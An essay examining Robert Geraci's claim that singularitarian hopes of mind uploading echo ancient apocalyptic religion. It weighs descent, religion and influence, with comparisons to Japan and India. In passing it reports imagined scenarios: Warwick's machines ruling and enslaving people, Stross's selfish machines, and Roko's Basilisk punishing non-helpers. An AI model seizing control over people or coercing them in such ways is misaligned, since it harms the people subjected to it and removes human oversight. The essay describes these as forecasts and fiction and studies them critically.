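# Robert Geraci on the Religious Roots of Apocalyptic AI and Singularitarian Thought

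## Who Robert Geraci is and what he means by Apocalyptic AI

Robert M. Geraci is an American scholar of religion who studies religious ideas in science and technology. He coined the term Apocalyptic AI for the belief that intelligent machines will soon bring a transcendent new world in which human minds live on as software. He finds this belief mainly in popular science books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and argues that it repeats the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic religion, with technology in the place of God.

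Geraci earned his undergraduate degree at the University of Texas at Austin in 1999 and his doctorate in religious studies at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2005. He taught for many years at Manhattan College (now Manhattan University) in New York. In 2024 he moved to Knox College in Illinois to take up a chair in the study of religion and culture, according to Knox College's *Knox Welcomes Seven New Tenure-Track Faculty Members* (2024). In an interview, AI and Faith's *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, he recalled reading popular books on robotics in graduate school, starting with Moravec's, and being astounded by the religious promises scientists made in them. He later went to see the engineers himself, spending the summer of 2007 as a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked.

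AI and Faith's *Dr. Robert M Geraci* lists five books. *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) expands a 2008 article of the same name and contains the argument that made his reputation. *Virtually Sacred* (2014) is about the online worlds World of Warcraft and Second Life. *Temples of Modernity* (2018) draws on fieldwork among scientists in southern India. *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* compares Indian and American stories about AI; Geraci dated it to 2021 in his Manhattan profile, *Robert Geraci*, but Knox College gives 2022. He self-published *Futureproofing Humanity* (2026), which is about existential risk.

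### The terms

In the strict sense, an apocalypse is a text in which God unveils hidden things to a human seer. The word comes from the Greek *apokalypsis*, "revelation", though in everyday English it means a catastrophe. Apocalypticism is the belief, expressed in such texts, that the present corrupt world will soon give way to a perfect one in which the saved live in transformed bodies. The historian John J. Collins described it as belief in "the imminent end of the ongoing struggle between good and evil" (quoted in a digest of Geraci's article in Bishop's *The Coming Kingdom*, 2021). This was good news to believers, and apocalypses encouraged people in times of hardship or persecution. For first-century Jews and Christians, the hardship was often Roman rule.

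Geraci draws on a handful of ancient writings. 1 Enoch is a collection of Jewish visions, parts of which date from about the third century BCE. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch are Jewish works from the decades after Roman soldiers destroyed the Jerusalem Temple in 70 CE, and both deal with why God allowed it. The letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation are Christian. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) summarizes the beliefs these writings share. Evil powers now make good people suffer, but God will soon defeat those powers and set up a kingdom free of evil. Because sin taints human beings as they are, those who enter the kingdom will receive glorified, angelic bodies. God has planned all of this from the start.

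The Singularity is a predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and progress becomes too fast to foresee. A singularitarian is someone who expects it. The forecast rests on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The argument is that if computing power keeps growing exponentially, machines will reach human-level intelligence and then quickly surpass it. Kurzweil treats Moore's Law as one case of a wider "Law of Accelerating Returns", under which all orderly systems, including human culture, develop exponentially. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?* for the Associated Press, reported that Kurzweil's latest book still predicts that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a millionfold by merging with machines.

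Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a mind from a brain into a computer. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans a conscious patient's brain one thin layer at a time, writes a program that behaves like that layer, and then removes the tissue. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty and the patient is running on a machine. Whether the patient has survived depends on what a person is. Moravec and Kurzweil hold that a person is a pattern of neural activity, so an exact copy of the pattern is as good as the original.

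Geraci classes Apocalyptic AI as one genre of transhumanism, the broader view that technology can and should overcome human limits, including death. Other transhumanists hope to do this through biotechnology, but Moravec and Kurzweil expect biotechnology to give people some extra years of health until they can leave their biological bodies.

### The comparison, element by element

Geraci has broken down the resemblance in slightly different ways. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism that recur in the robotics books: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In his 2010 book, he described a dualism underlying all three. His critic Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, quotes him as writing that Apocalyptic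 AI resolves "a dualistic conflict between the mundane physical and the transcendental virtual". Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarised the theory in a list of four elements, beginning with the dualism of mind and body.

The ancient dualism is moral and separates the present from the future. In 4 Ezra, God has made a present world full of sorrow and a future world to replace it. According to Geraci, Moravec and Kurzweil instead count mind, machine, knowledge and the virtual as good, and body, biology, ignorance and the physical as bad. Kurzweil wrote in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), "We will be software, not hardware."

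This is the loosest of the four matches. Paul expected God to raise the body and change it, not to free the mind from it. Moravec and Kurzweil are not dualists in the philosopher's sense either, since they think of the mind as a pattern in matter that other matter could carry equally well. But both outlooks treat one half of reality as worth saving and the other half as holding it back. Geraci had noticed part of the difficulty by 2006, when he used "misembodiment" for the odd position of an uploaded person, who still needs a computer to run on but for whom the human body no longer matters.

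Alienation follows from the ranking. The writers of 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch lived under a foreign empire, with the Temple in ruins. Moravec and Kurzweil complain that human brains learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think before they die. Moravec thinks the worst thing about a person's death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function." In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) adds that "earth-adapted biological humans" are badly equipped to explore and settle the universe. Geraci calls the resulting mood despair, which seems too strong. The ancient writers and Moravec are all dissatisfied with the world as it is, but the ancient writers had enemies they wanted God to deal with, while Moravec objects only to the limits of human biology.

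The accounts of the world that follows match more closely. Revelation ends with a new heaven, a new earth and a city, the New Jerusalem, where there is no more death or pain. Moravec and Kurzweil expect a world of computation, first in cyberspace and then across the cosmos, as intelligent machines turn more and more matter into thinking matter. Kurzweil predicts that the "dumb" stuff of the universe will become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", and he describes this as the universe waking up. Moravec foresees robots spreading outward and leaving behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". Both men expect a different order of things to replace the existing world soon, rather than improve it.

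The resemblance is closest in what becomes of human beings. "Flesh and blood cannot inherit the Kingdom," Paul told the Corinthians, and he promised them imperishable bodies instead. In 2 Baruch the righteous take on the splendour of angels. Kurzweil writes that people who spend their time in a virtual environment do not need real bodies, because there "a virtual body will do just fine". Frequent backups would make them immortal. Moravec and Kurzweil also suggest an equivalent to the resurrection of the dead, in which minds with enough computing power could simulate dead people so finely that the simulation would be the person again. This raises the old puzzle of whether a resurrected person is the one who died or only a very good likeness. A believer could leave that question to God, but Moravec and Kurzweil have only their theory that a person is a pattern, so their promise holds only if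 the theory is right.

### The thousand years and the Mind Fire

The most specific parallel Geraci offers concerns the order of events. In Revelation 20, an angel chains Satan for a thousand years, and the martyrs come back to life and reign with Christ. This golden age takes place on the old earth and ends when Satan gets loose and raises an army, which fire from heaven destroys. God then judges the dead, the old heaven and earth vanish, and the New Jerusalem comes down. So there are two paradises, a temporary one within history and a permanent one after it. 4 Ezra has a similar scheme, in which a messiah reigns for four hundred years and then dies before the final judgement.

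Moravec's future also comes in two stages. In the first, robots improve until they can do all human work, and people live at leisure off a fully automated economy. His mid-1990s timetable, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, has four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade. The first generation arrives in 2000–2010 with roughly reptile-level processing power, and the last surpasses humanity "in mind and body". Moravec advertises "arrangements for a comfortable human existence" in *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, and in the book itself, *Robot* (1999), he calls the result a "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden. At this stage, people still have their bodies and the earth has not yet been transformed.

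That arrangement does not last either. Robots expand into space, compete for matter and energy, and rework whatever they occupy into ever more refined forms. Human beings who want to take part upload their minds. Biological life gives way as a wave of computation, which Moravec calls the "Mind Fire", spreads across the universe. Geraci and Robinson compare the two sequences, which both move from a paradise on earth, through the radical overthrow of the old conditions of life, to a transcendent world without end.

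Moravec's two stages match Revelation's in outline but differ in content. Revelation's thousand years are a reward for people who died for their faith, whereas Moravec's automated economy supports everyone alive at the time. Revelation puts a war and a judgement between the two stages. Moravec has neither, although Hugo de Garis, another author on Geraci's list, does predict a war over whether to build godlike machines. The order of events also has a simpler explanation. If robots will one day do all human work, they will start on Earth, where that work is done, and if they go on improving, they will eventually need the far larger supply of matter and energy elsewhere. Someone who knew nothing of the Bible could arrive at two stages this way. Geraci and Robinson see "obvious influence" from the Christian scheme, but likeness alone cannot establish influence. That depends on how the pattern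 passed from Christianity to engineers.

### Can evolution do the work of God?

The most obvious difference between the two bodies of belief is that almost all the writers Geraci studies reject the God of the Bible. Geraci argues that they replace God but keep the same glorious future. As he told Fauria, they "slide out God and slide in … your pick of cosmic science laws".

In an apocalypse, God at least guarantees that the end will come and ensures that the right people benefit. Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns is meant to provide the first guarantee, and de Garis goes further, suggesting that the laws of physics themselves may lead to supremely intelligent machines. Moravec can be more cautious than Geraci's summary allows. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) writes that a "loose parallel with the evolution of animal intelligence suggests one future course" for machines, and he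 offers only an analogy, comparing factory equipment without computers to single-celled organisms and the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates. Kurzweil's law extrapolates from past growth, which gives a reason to expect more growth but falls well short of guaranteeing it. Believers seem to know this. Nobody in 4 Ezra worries that the public might stop God, but Bishop notes that many believers in Apocalyptic AI fear that a public turn from science to religion, or a war over the machines, could keep the promised world from arriving.

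Technological evolution can replace God as the source of inevitability, at least for those who trust the curve of technological progress, but it cannot vindicate people who have suffered, and in the ancient texts God's victory is for their sake. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces, regardless of who deserved better. Moravec's substitute for God's justice is the market. He expected that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that manufacturers would soon stop making it. Geraci contrasts this with the novels of Charles Stross, in which selfish machines run the world after the Singularity and some of them use uploaded human minds as currency. Stross's machines are fiction, but Moravec gives little reason to think that customers could always refuse a bad product, especially in a universe where, on his own account, competitive success goes to whoever uses matter and space most efficiently.

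### Would any hopeful forecast fit?

Geraci sometimes states the apocalyptic pattern so broadly that it risks explaining little. In the AI and Faith interview, he said that ancient apocalyptic theology and its technological counterpart both expect "an imminent transition to a glorious and perfect new world" that solves the problems of this one. Much revolutionary politics would also fit that description. Geraci admitted in the same interview that, as a scholar of religion, he may be inclined to see religion everywhere, as a worker with a hammer sees nails, though he did not think he was far wrong.

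Geraci's full list of four elements is stricter. Fauria quotes a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who imagines AI defeating most diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty, perhaps within five to ten years. The change he describes is hopeful and imminent, but people keep their bodies and remain in this world, with less illness and more democracy. The passage also contains no dualism of mind and body. It has some of the hope and urgency of an apocalypse but little of the structure. The comparison can therefore rule out some forecasts, provided that whoever uses it requires all four elements.

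Geraci's list of four would exclude more if he had added a fifth item, the expectation that the change will come soon. Many Platonists also valued the soul above the body, felt out of place in the material world and hoped for a purer existence elsewhere, but they were not apocalyptic, because they did not expect the whole world to change within a generation or two. Geraci often writes about this urgency, saying that God will act "imminently" and that evolution will free people from the body "very soon!", yet he includes imminence in neither his list of three nor his list of four. It distinguishes Moravec and Kurzweil from other people who have disliked having a body as much as anything on the lists does.

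### Warwick and Levy

Geraci himself says that two of the writers he counts as supporters do not quite fit. Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, thinks that human beings will become cyborgs, adding computers to their brains but keeping their bodies. (Bishop appears to credit Warwick with a passage about people porting their "mind file" into machines, but the words are Kurzweil's, and Warwick's position is nearly the opposite.) Warwick is also much gloomier, and the new world he describes is not a heaven. In Bishop's account, his scenario for 2050 has machines that outwit human beings, may rule the planet and keep people as slaves.

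Warwick's view of the body is closer to Paul's than Moravec's is. Paul describes the saved as people with transformed bodies, which fits a cyborg better than a mind uploaded to a computer. Warwick therefore fits the comparison if the criterion is transformation of the body, but not if it is escape from the flesh, which Paul may not meet either. Geraci's phrase "purified bodies" covers both criteria, which makes the comparison easier to draw but less exact.

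David Levy, a chess master who writes about AI, is a vaguer exception. Geraci finds that Levy's 2006 book does not make clear whether people will upload their minds or become cyborgs, or how they would do either. He keeps Levy on the list because Levy later expressed sympathy with Moravec and Kurzweil, but sympathy is weak evidence that Levy belongs there. An author who expects very intelligent machines but has no settled view of what happens to human beings lacks the element on which the religious parallel is strongest.

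Geraci presents these two cases as disagreements within Apocalyptic AI, which is fair, since ancient apocalyptic writers also disagreed among themselves. But the label then covers people who hold anywhere from two to four of the defining beliefs. Moravec and Kurzweil set out all of them at length in print, and Geraci calls their four books the principal texts of the movement. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and de Garis also expect a Singularity and uploading. For anyone less central to the movement, a reader cannot tell from the label alone which of the beliefs the person holds.

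## Whether Apocalyptic AI comes from Christianity, counts as religion and has influence

Geraci holds that Apocalyptic AI not only resembles Christianity but descends from it, that it is a kind of religion, and that it affects how engineers, governments and the public think about machines. Each claim needs its own evidence. A resemblance between two sets of beliefs does not show how either arose. Something can also come from a religion without being religious, as the Gregorian calendar came from the Catholic Church but using it is not a religious act. Even if Apocalyptic AI is a religion, that does not show it has influence, because many religions have had hardly any followers.

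### Descent

In his 2010 article, Geraci attributes the hopes of Moravec and Kurzweil to the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. In *Religion among Robots*, Geraci (2024) writes that most Jews stopped expecting the imminent salvation of the world almost two thousand years ago, but Christians kept the expectation, and it became especially strong among American Protestants. Geraci thinks it is now so widespread in the United States that it persists among people who have left the churches or call themselves atheists, and who still believe in the things God was supposed to provide without believing in God.

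Geraci relies on three earlier scholars. The historian David Noble traced the mixture of religious hope and technical work back to medieval Europe, where Christians openly gave religious reasons for improving their tools, such as regaining the perfection Adam had lost. The philosopher Mary Midgley argued that twentieth-century science offered its own salvation, in competition with the churches. Mircea Eliade, a historian of religions, noticed in the 1960s that modern artists still pursued transcendence in secular work, and Geraci takes from him the idea that the sacred can survive in camouflage.

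Noble's history bears most directly on whether Apocalyptic AI comes from Christianity, because it deals with people who said they were doing God's work. Midgley could be right even if scientists had come up with their version of salvation on their own. Eliade's idea of camouflaged religion explains how an atheist could hold a religious hope without knowing it, but it is hard to test, because anyone who accepts it would expect an engineer to deny having a religious motive.

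A record of how the ideas reached Moravec and Kurzweil, such as what they read or what their parents taught them, would be better evidence of inheritance. Shared details that the subject does not require would also help, just as a teacher suspects copying when two pupils make the same odd mistake. The wish to live forever does not help, because people had it long before Christianity. A third test would compare engineers who grew up in apocalyptic churches with similar engineers who did not. This comparison might show little difference even if Geraci is right, because he thinks American culture spreads the pattern to people outside the churches too. He would then need to compare countries. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted mind uploading by studying ancient Christianity, and says only that the connection is clear in hindsight.

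One of Geraci's own examples shows how hard it is to establish a religious cause, even when there is a record. Two AI researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were apparently descended from Rabbi Loew of Prague, who according to legend made a golem, a man of clay brought to life. Each had learned the same incantation for waking it. He notes that neither said this heritage had led to a career in AI.

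The German scholar of religion Oliver Krüger (2019), in *Virtualität und Unsterblichkeit*, gives a more specific history, in which ideas of progress and evolution matter more than ancient apocalypses. He is not answering Geraci, whose name appears in neither the bibliography nor the index. Krüger traces the view that humans are machines to materialist readers of Descartes, above all La Mettrie, an eighteenth-century French philosopher whom he places among the critics of religion. Cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication, then defined life as information processing. Copying a person into a computer would make no sense without some such view, so an essential part of Apocalyptic AI owes a good deal to critics of Christianity.

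The singularitarian view of history is a separate question. Scholars have long argued about whether the modern belief in progress is a secular form of the Christian belief in providence, as the philosopher Karl Löwith thought. The philosopher Hans Blumenberg denied this and proposed a way to distinguish the two. In Christian teaching about the end of the world, an event breaks into history from outside, whereas a believer in progress extends a process already visible in the present into the future. Blumenberg also asked whether people can reach the goal by their own efforts or must wait for grace.

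By these tests Kurzweil belongs mostly with progress, since he extrapolates from the growth of computing power and expects engineers to do the work. The Singularity is harder to classify. It comes from within history, but nobody living before it can foresee what follows, so it looks more like an interruption than a continuation.

Krüger thinks both sides of this old argument separated religion from progress too sharply, because they relied mainly on French writers who were hostile to the Church. Most British and American philosophers of progress thought God had planned it. In the eighteenth century, Joseph Priestley taught that people should use their God-given abilities to build a better world. Josiah Strong, an American minister who died in 1916, wrote that "the truths of science are God's truths" and took his country's economic and political success as a sign that Christ's thousand-year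 reign would begin there.

This supports a Christian ancestry, but not the one Geraci emphasizes. In 4 Ezra and Revelation, the faithful wait for God to overthrow a hostile empire. Priestley and Strong expected human work to help bring about the better world, and Moravec and Kurzweil are closer to Priestley and Strong than to the ancient texts. An engineer could have picked up this outlook from American optimism about technology without absorbing Revelation.

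Krüger also identifies a possible modern source in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard described evolution as moving towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. The physicist Frank Tipler took over this history of the cosmos but left out Christ. In Krüger's view, Moravec adopted Teilhard's history superficially, probably through Tipler, while Kurzweil reproduced its structure without its vocabulary. Tipler did draw on Teilhard, but Kurzweil's debt is again inferred from a resemblance, though a more specific one, to a particular modern author rather than a whole religious tradition.

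Christianity therefore seems likely to have had some influence on how singularitarians think about history, probably through theories of progress and evolution. Geraci's claim that secular Americans absorbed the apocalyptic pattern directly from their surroundings is less well supported.

### Religion

Geraci takes his definition of religion from David Chidester, a historian of religions, who defines it as "the negotiation of what it means to be human" in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanists easily qualify as religious under this definition because they argue about what human beings are and hope to become something greater. But the definition is so wide that it might also include a philosopher who compares human minds with those of animals and possible machines.

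Chidester also supplied the term "authentic fake" for something that is fraudulent as religion but does real religious work by giving people a sense of transcendence, a purpose and a community. Scholars have found religion of this kind in professional sport and in the marketing of Coca-Cola. Geraci calls the Apocalyptic AI strand of transhumanism a clear example. The term is in some tension with his claim that transhumanist groups meet a reasonable definition of religious practice, because if doing religious work is enough to make something a religion, it is not obvious what is fake about it.

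At other times Geraci looks at what people believe rather than what the belief does for them. Geraci and Robinson write that people who advocate a future of immortal uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work". In 2024 Geraci called the belief that humans will become immortal and godlike "transparently religious", whether God or the laws of physics are supposed to bring it about.

Someone who reads a book by Kurzweil alone at home and finds it convincing has a religious belief by the second standard, but by the first it depends on whether the book gives that reader a purpose or a community. Transhumanists do have communities, including the World Transhumanist Association (now Humanity+) and the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which set out to make mind uploading possible. Some authors also describe their work in religious terms. Kurzweil called his a "spiritual quest" and wrote about the need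 for a new religion.

Geraci uses a theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge to explain why people would look to technology for salvation. People trade with one another for things they lack. Everyone wants health and most people want not to die, but no human can supply immortality, so, according to Stark and Bainbridge, people invented gods as trading partners who could. Geraci adds that people who stop trusting the gods will look for another supplier, and that in the twentieth century science seemed to be a good one. He admits that the theory cannot be proved as an account of how religion began and "may be wildly inaccurate", but he thinks it fits the present perfectly.

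If it does, it weakens Geraci's claim that Apocalyptic AI descends from Christianity. On the exchange theory, people want immortality because they are human and turn to whoever seems able to provide it, so an atheist engineer could want it without any Christian influence. Christianity might still explain why the promise is of a sudden change to the whole world, but it would no longer be needed to explain the promise of eternal life.

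Bainbridge is also a transhumanist and helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers. He thinks technology will eventually drive out religion by giving people real rewards in place of psychological compensation. This is a stronger reply to Geraci than saying that transhumanism is scientific. A vaccine may answer the same wish as a prayer without being religious. But the reply works only for technology that exists. Until somebody can upload a mind, the promise of uploading offers the same kind of comfort that Bainbridge finds in religion.

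Other transhumanists distance themselves more from religion. Most of their groups describe themselves as philosophical or scientific. According to Krüger, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky see religion as an obstacle to overcoming human biology, or even as an enemy, and are visibly uneasy when others combine it with transhumanism. Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and another founder of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, is much more welcoming to religion. Singularity Weblog's *Giulio Prisco on The Turing Church* presents his organizations as offering an alternative to what the major religions promise. Prisco calls transhumanism an "unreligion", meaning that it has many of the benefits of religion and none of its drawbacks. Geraci's own description is similar, but includes the word "fake".

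These are answers to the general charge that transhumanism is a religion, not to Geraci's 2010 book. Ali, who does respond to Geraci directly, accepts that religion matters but objects that Geraci neglects its connection with race. Krüger criticises others for calling the movement a religion, but the objection applies to Geraci too. Transhumanists include both practising Christians and fierce critics of religion, so no single verdict fits them all. Krüger prefers to ask what particular transhumanists do with religious ideas. This question is more useful, since Prisco and Bostrom plainly use those ideas differently.

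### Influence among engineers and enthusiasts

Geraci grants that Apocalyptic AI has "no bearing on the details of robotics research". People can build a firefighting robot without believing in mind uploading. But he claims that such beliefs shape what people expect from robots and what they are willing to pay for.

Even at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Many of the older faculty knew Moravec, and many had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after Moravec left, but quite a few knew the ideas from science fiction. These are Geraci's impressions, without counts, and they suggest that people were more familiar with the ideas than convinced by them.

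Geraci also surveyed robotics hobbyists through the website robots.net and other outlets. Thirty percent of respondents had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, most often by Moravec or Kurzweil. His article does not report how many people answered, so readers cannot judge how precise the figure is. Respondents chose to take part, and people who like such books may have been more likely to do so. Even if the figure is accurate, 70 percent of a very receptive group had read none of the books, and those who had read one did not necessarily believe it.

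For the 2010 book, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and devotees of Second Life, where users meet through virtual bodies called avatars. He found that Apocalyptic AI had a strong presence among transhumanists there and, in a looser form, among many other users. People who already spend much of their lives in a virtual body are an obvious audience for the idea of moving into one permanently. Interviews with devotees can show how they think about this, but not how common the idea is among ordinary users, let alone players of other games, so they can't establish the claim in Oxford University Press's advertising for the book that Apocalyptic AI is "the ideology of choice for online gamers".

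The June 2008 issue of *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering society's magazine, carried a special report on the Singularity and reached more than 385,000 professionals. Most contributors agreed that the brain is a computer and that a machine could in principle equal it, but they thought this was centuries away at the earliest. Some opposed all talk of a Singularity. Only two essays, by the economist Robin Hanson and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, supported the idea.

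Geraci acknowledges all this and argues that the editors would not have commissioned the report unless they took the subject seriously. That is reasonable, but he also treats a sceptical profile of Kurzweil in *Rolling Stone* as a sign of influence, since the publicity might win converts. If both friendly and hostile articles count, the number of articles can only measure how well known the belief is, not whether engineers were coming to accept it.

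There is better evidence that Kurzweil's fame grew quickly. When Krüger attended a transhumanist congress in London in 2000, nobody he spoke to had heard of Kurzweil, though *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had come out the year before. Krüger had expected the movement to fade. He credits Kurzweil's 2005 book and the founding of Singularity University with reviving the debate.

### Influence on policy and education

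Some believers in Apocalyptic AI held posts in the US government. From 2001 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored conferences on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and neuroscience to improve human performance. Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, and Bainbridge, who ran one of its computing programmes, edited the proceedings. They argued that human enhancement should be a national priority at every level of education. According to Geraci, Bainbridge and many other participants openly accepted the promises of Apocalyptic AI.

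Congress then passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which became law on 3 December 2003. Kurzweil testified in favour of it and told Congress that human beings were "not staying with the limitations of biology". Legislators discussed cyborgs and hyperintelligent machines. The final text mentions both as a concern, but legislators can worry about a technology without hoping for salvation through it.

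Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil "and others" led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. But nanotechnology also promised new materials, medicines and electronics, and he does not separate Kurzweil's influence from that of the other advocates or of these more ordinary attractions. To show that Apocalyptic AI increased the spending, he would need to identify legislators whom it persuaded to vote for the bill, or a part of the budget that only its believers wanted.

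The clearest sign of influence is a 2007 report by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress. It refers to Kurzweil, discusses the Singularity, and uses the possibility of one to support its conclusion that "it is difficult to overestimate nanotechnology's likely implications for society." A committee report, however, neither allocates money nor makes law. In Britain, a 2007 report for the government's Office of Science and Technology discussed intelligent machines but described them as unlikely, and some scientists dismissed even that discussion as uninformed.

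Geraci regards Singularity University as the most dramatic proof of the movement's power. Kurzweil and his partners set it up at a NASA research park in California with money from Google and several entrepreneurs, and it used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme.

The applicants may have wanted the training or the contacts without expecting to live forever in a computer. The nine-week course covered ten fields. AI and robotics together made up one, and the others included energy, medicine, space, law and finance. Peter Diamandis, the university's vice-chancellor, promoted a ten-day version to executives as a guide to technologies that might change their companies within five to ten years. Judging by the number of applications, Kurzweil's name did not put ambitious people off, and it may have attracted them.

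### Belief inside AI companies

Since Geraci's first publications, believers have become easier to find near the top of the AI industry. Kurzweil became a director of engineering at Google in 2012. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* reports that in 2018 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and 24 other people arranged for the company Nectome to preserve their brains for later digitization. Altman told *MIT Technology Review*, "I assume my brain will be uploaded to the cloud." The Truthdig article also says that Google co-founder Larry Page sees digital life as the next step in "cosmic evolution", a view that could have come from Moravec.

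Some cases at the edges of the industry are more openly religious. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes Way of the Future, an attempt to organize believers around an all-powerful AI, and Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. The thought experiment has a god and a judgement, but fear has largely replaced the hope that Geraci found in Moravec and Kurzweil.

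Scholars and essayists have taken up Geraci's way of reading the industry. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) applies it to current promises that technology will repair a broken world, extend the life of the body and free the mind from its physical limits. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Religion* (2026) argues more broadly that Western religious culture shapes AI. Both works interpret how people talk and think about machines, but neither measures how many people at AI companies expect their minds to be uploaded.

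Altman's statement is stronger evidence of belief than anything in the *Spectrum* issue, because he was speaking for himself and had arranged to act on it. But he was talking about his own brain, not OpenAI's plans. The company sells software that people use for writing and programming, and it would have good commercial reasons to build it even if Altman expected to die like everyone else.

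## Japan and India as alternatives to the American story

Testing Geraci's argument requires evidence from outside the United States. If apocalyptic Christianity shapes what Americans expect from intelligent machines, people who grew up among other religions should expect something different. If engineers everywhere had the same hopes, the explanation would more likely be the technology itself or a universal fear of death. Geraci wrote about Japan in *Spiritual Robots* (2006) and again in 2010, and began fieldwork in India in 2012. He also wanted to show that people could tell stories about AI other than Moravec's and Kurzweil's.

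### Robots in Japan

In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, a spiritual power called kami can be present in trees, rocks, rivers, people and the things people make, so a robot can have a spirit too. Geraci quotes the engineer Minoru Asada, who thinks this animism leads Japanese people to see a machine as "a friend or partner". Few Japanese would call themselves Shintoists, but Geraci follows Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, in holding that people there pick up religious ideas and customs without recognising them as religious.

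Buddhism provides a second connection. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have "the potential for buddhahood". Geraci warns that journalists have read too much into this. Mori doubts that anyone can be sure a robot will ever be conscious. He argues that robots must have the Buddha-nature because everything has it. Moravec expects machines to save people, whereas Mori only includes machines in a salvation open to everything.

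Geraci writes that in 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and it looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some people prayed to it. He adds that when companies began to install industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites in the factories and workers brought flowers. He concludes that religion affects both how engineers make technology and how the public receives it.

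Most of this evidence concerns whether people welcome robots, not whether they expect to become software. A worker could bring flowers to a welding robot and also hope to upload his mind. A more direct comparison would look at what Japanese engineers predict about death and the distant future.

Hannah Gould and Keiko Nishimura studied Pepper, a humanoid robot that conducts Buddhist funeral rites. According to AI and Faith's *The Ethics of Everything*, they trace Japan's interest in robots with bodies, rather than disembodied minds, to two causes. The first is a strand of Buddhist thought in which there is no fixed self and a person depends on bodily experience. Someone who believed that would have little reason to think a copied pattern could carry the self into a computer. The second is Japan's postwar pacifist constitution, which steered robotics towards social welfare.

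Other scholars give politics a larger role. Šabanović (2014) attributes Japan's reputation as a "robot nation" to sustained work by policymakers, scientists and industry. Katsuno and White (2023) argue that government and companies promoted this image and a nostalgic idea of Japanese animism to establish the country's position in the world. On this view, Asada's remark about machines as friends is part of the publicity and cannot explain why the publicity worked.

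In 2024 Geraci accepted most of this. He wrote that Japan's status as a robot nation "is not magically inherent in the Japanese psyche" and that an ageing population and the post-war economy had given officials and companies their opportunity. But he thought his critics had not explained why the story appeals to Japanese people, and suggested that the country's religious history made it possible to connect animism with robots. This claim is weaker than his 2010 one, because religion now helps to explain how the government and companies could present robots to the public, but explains much less about why Japan built so many.

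Some of his newer examples also weaken the link between religion and robots. Priests at the Kōdaiji temple in Kyoto regard a robot called Mindar as an incarnation of Kannon, a Buddhist figure of compassion, but not every visitor experiences it that way. Buddhist priests hold funerals for robot pets, but American soldiers, who have no Shinto tradition, also give commendations to robots destroyed in service. A Thai philosopher has said that a robot could reach enlightenment, and the Dalai Lama once allowed that consciousness might be reborn in a computer, yet Buddhist belief has not produced robot nations outside Japan.

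### Fieldwork in Bangalore

Geraci knew Japanese robotics mainly through other people's books, but in India he interviewed engineers himself. According to his summary for the International Society for Science and Religion (ISSR), he spent five months at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore in 2012–13 and interviewed nearly 100 scientists and engineers from universities, companies and hacker groups. Dozens of them began by telling him that religion and science had nothing to do with each other in India, but the conversations then turned to rituals in laboratories and images of gods in offices. According to Knox College, he returned to Bangalore in 2018–19 for a project on religion, community and handcraft technologies at the National Institute of Advanced Studies.

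The ritual he has written about most is Ayudha Puja, a South Indian festival whose name is usually translated as "worship of the machines". *Religious Rites and Scientific Communities* (Thomas and Geraci, 2018) combines Geraci's interviews with a year of fieldwork by the sociologist Renny Thomas, and the two men attended the festival together in 2016. The festival began among warriors, who cleaned and honoured their weapons, and farmers and others later added their own tools. At the institute, staff clean the workshops, hang garlands on the equipment and mark it with sandalwood paste or vermilion. A priest or staff member chants Sanskrit verses before pictures of gods such as Ganesha and Lakshmi, blesses food and hands it out. The ceremony takes twenty to thirty minutes. The workshops then generally stay closed for two days, which annoyed at least one materials scientist. One professor estimated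 that 80 percent of the institute takes part, and a self-described atheist said he came to show support and to eat the food.

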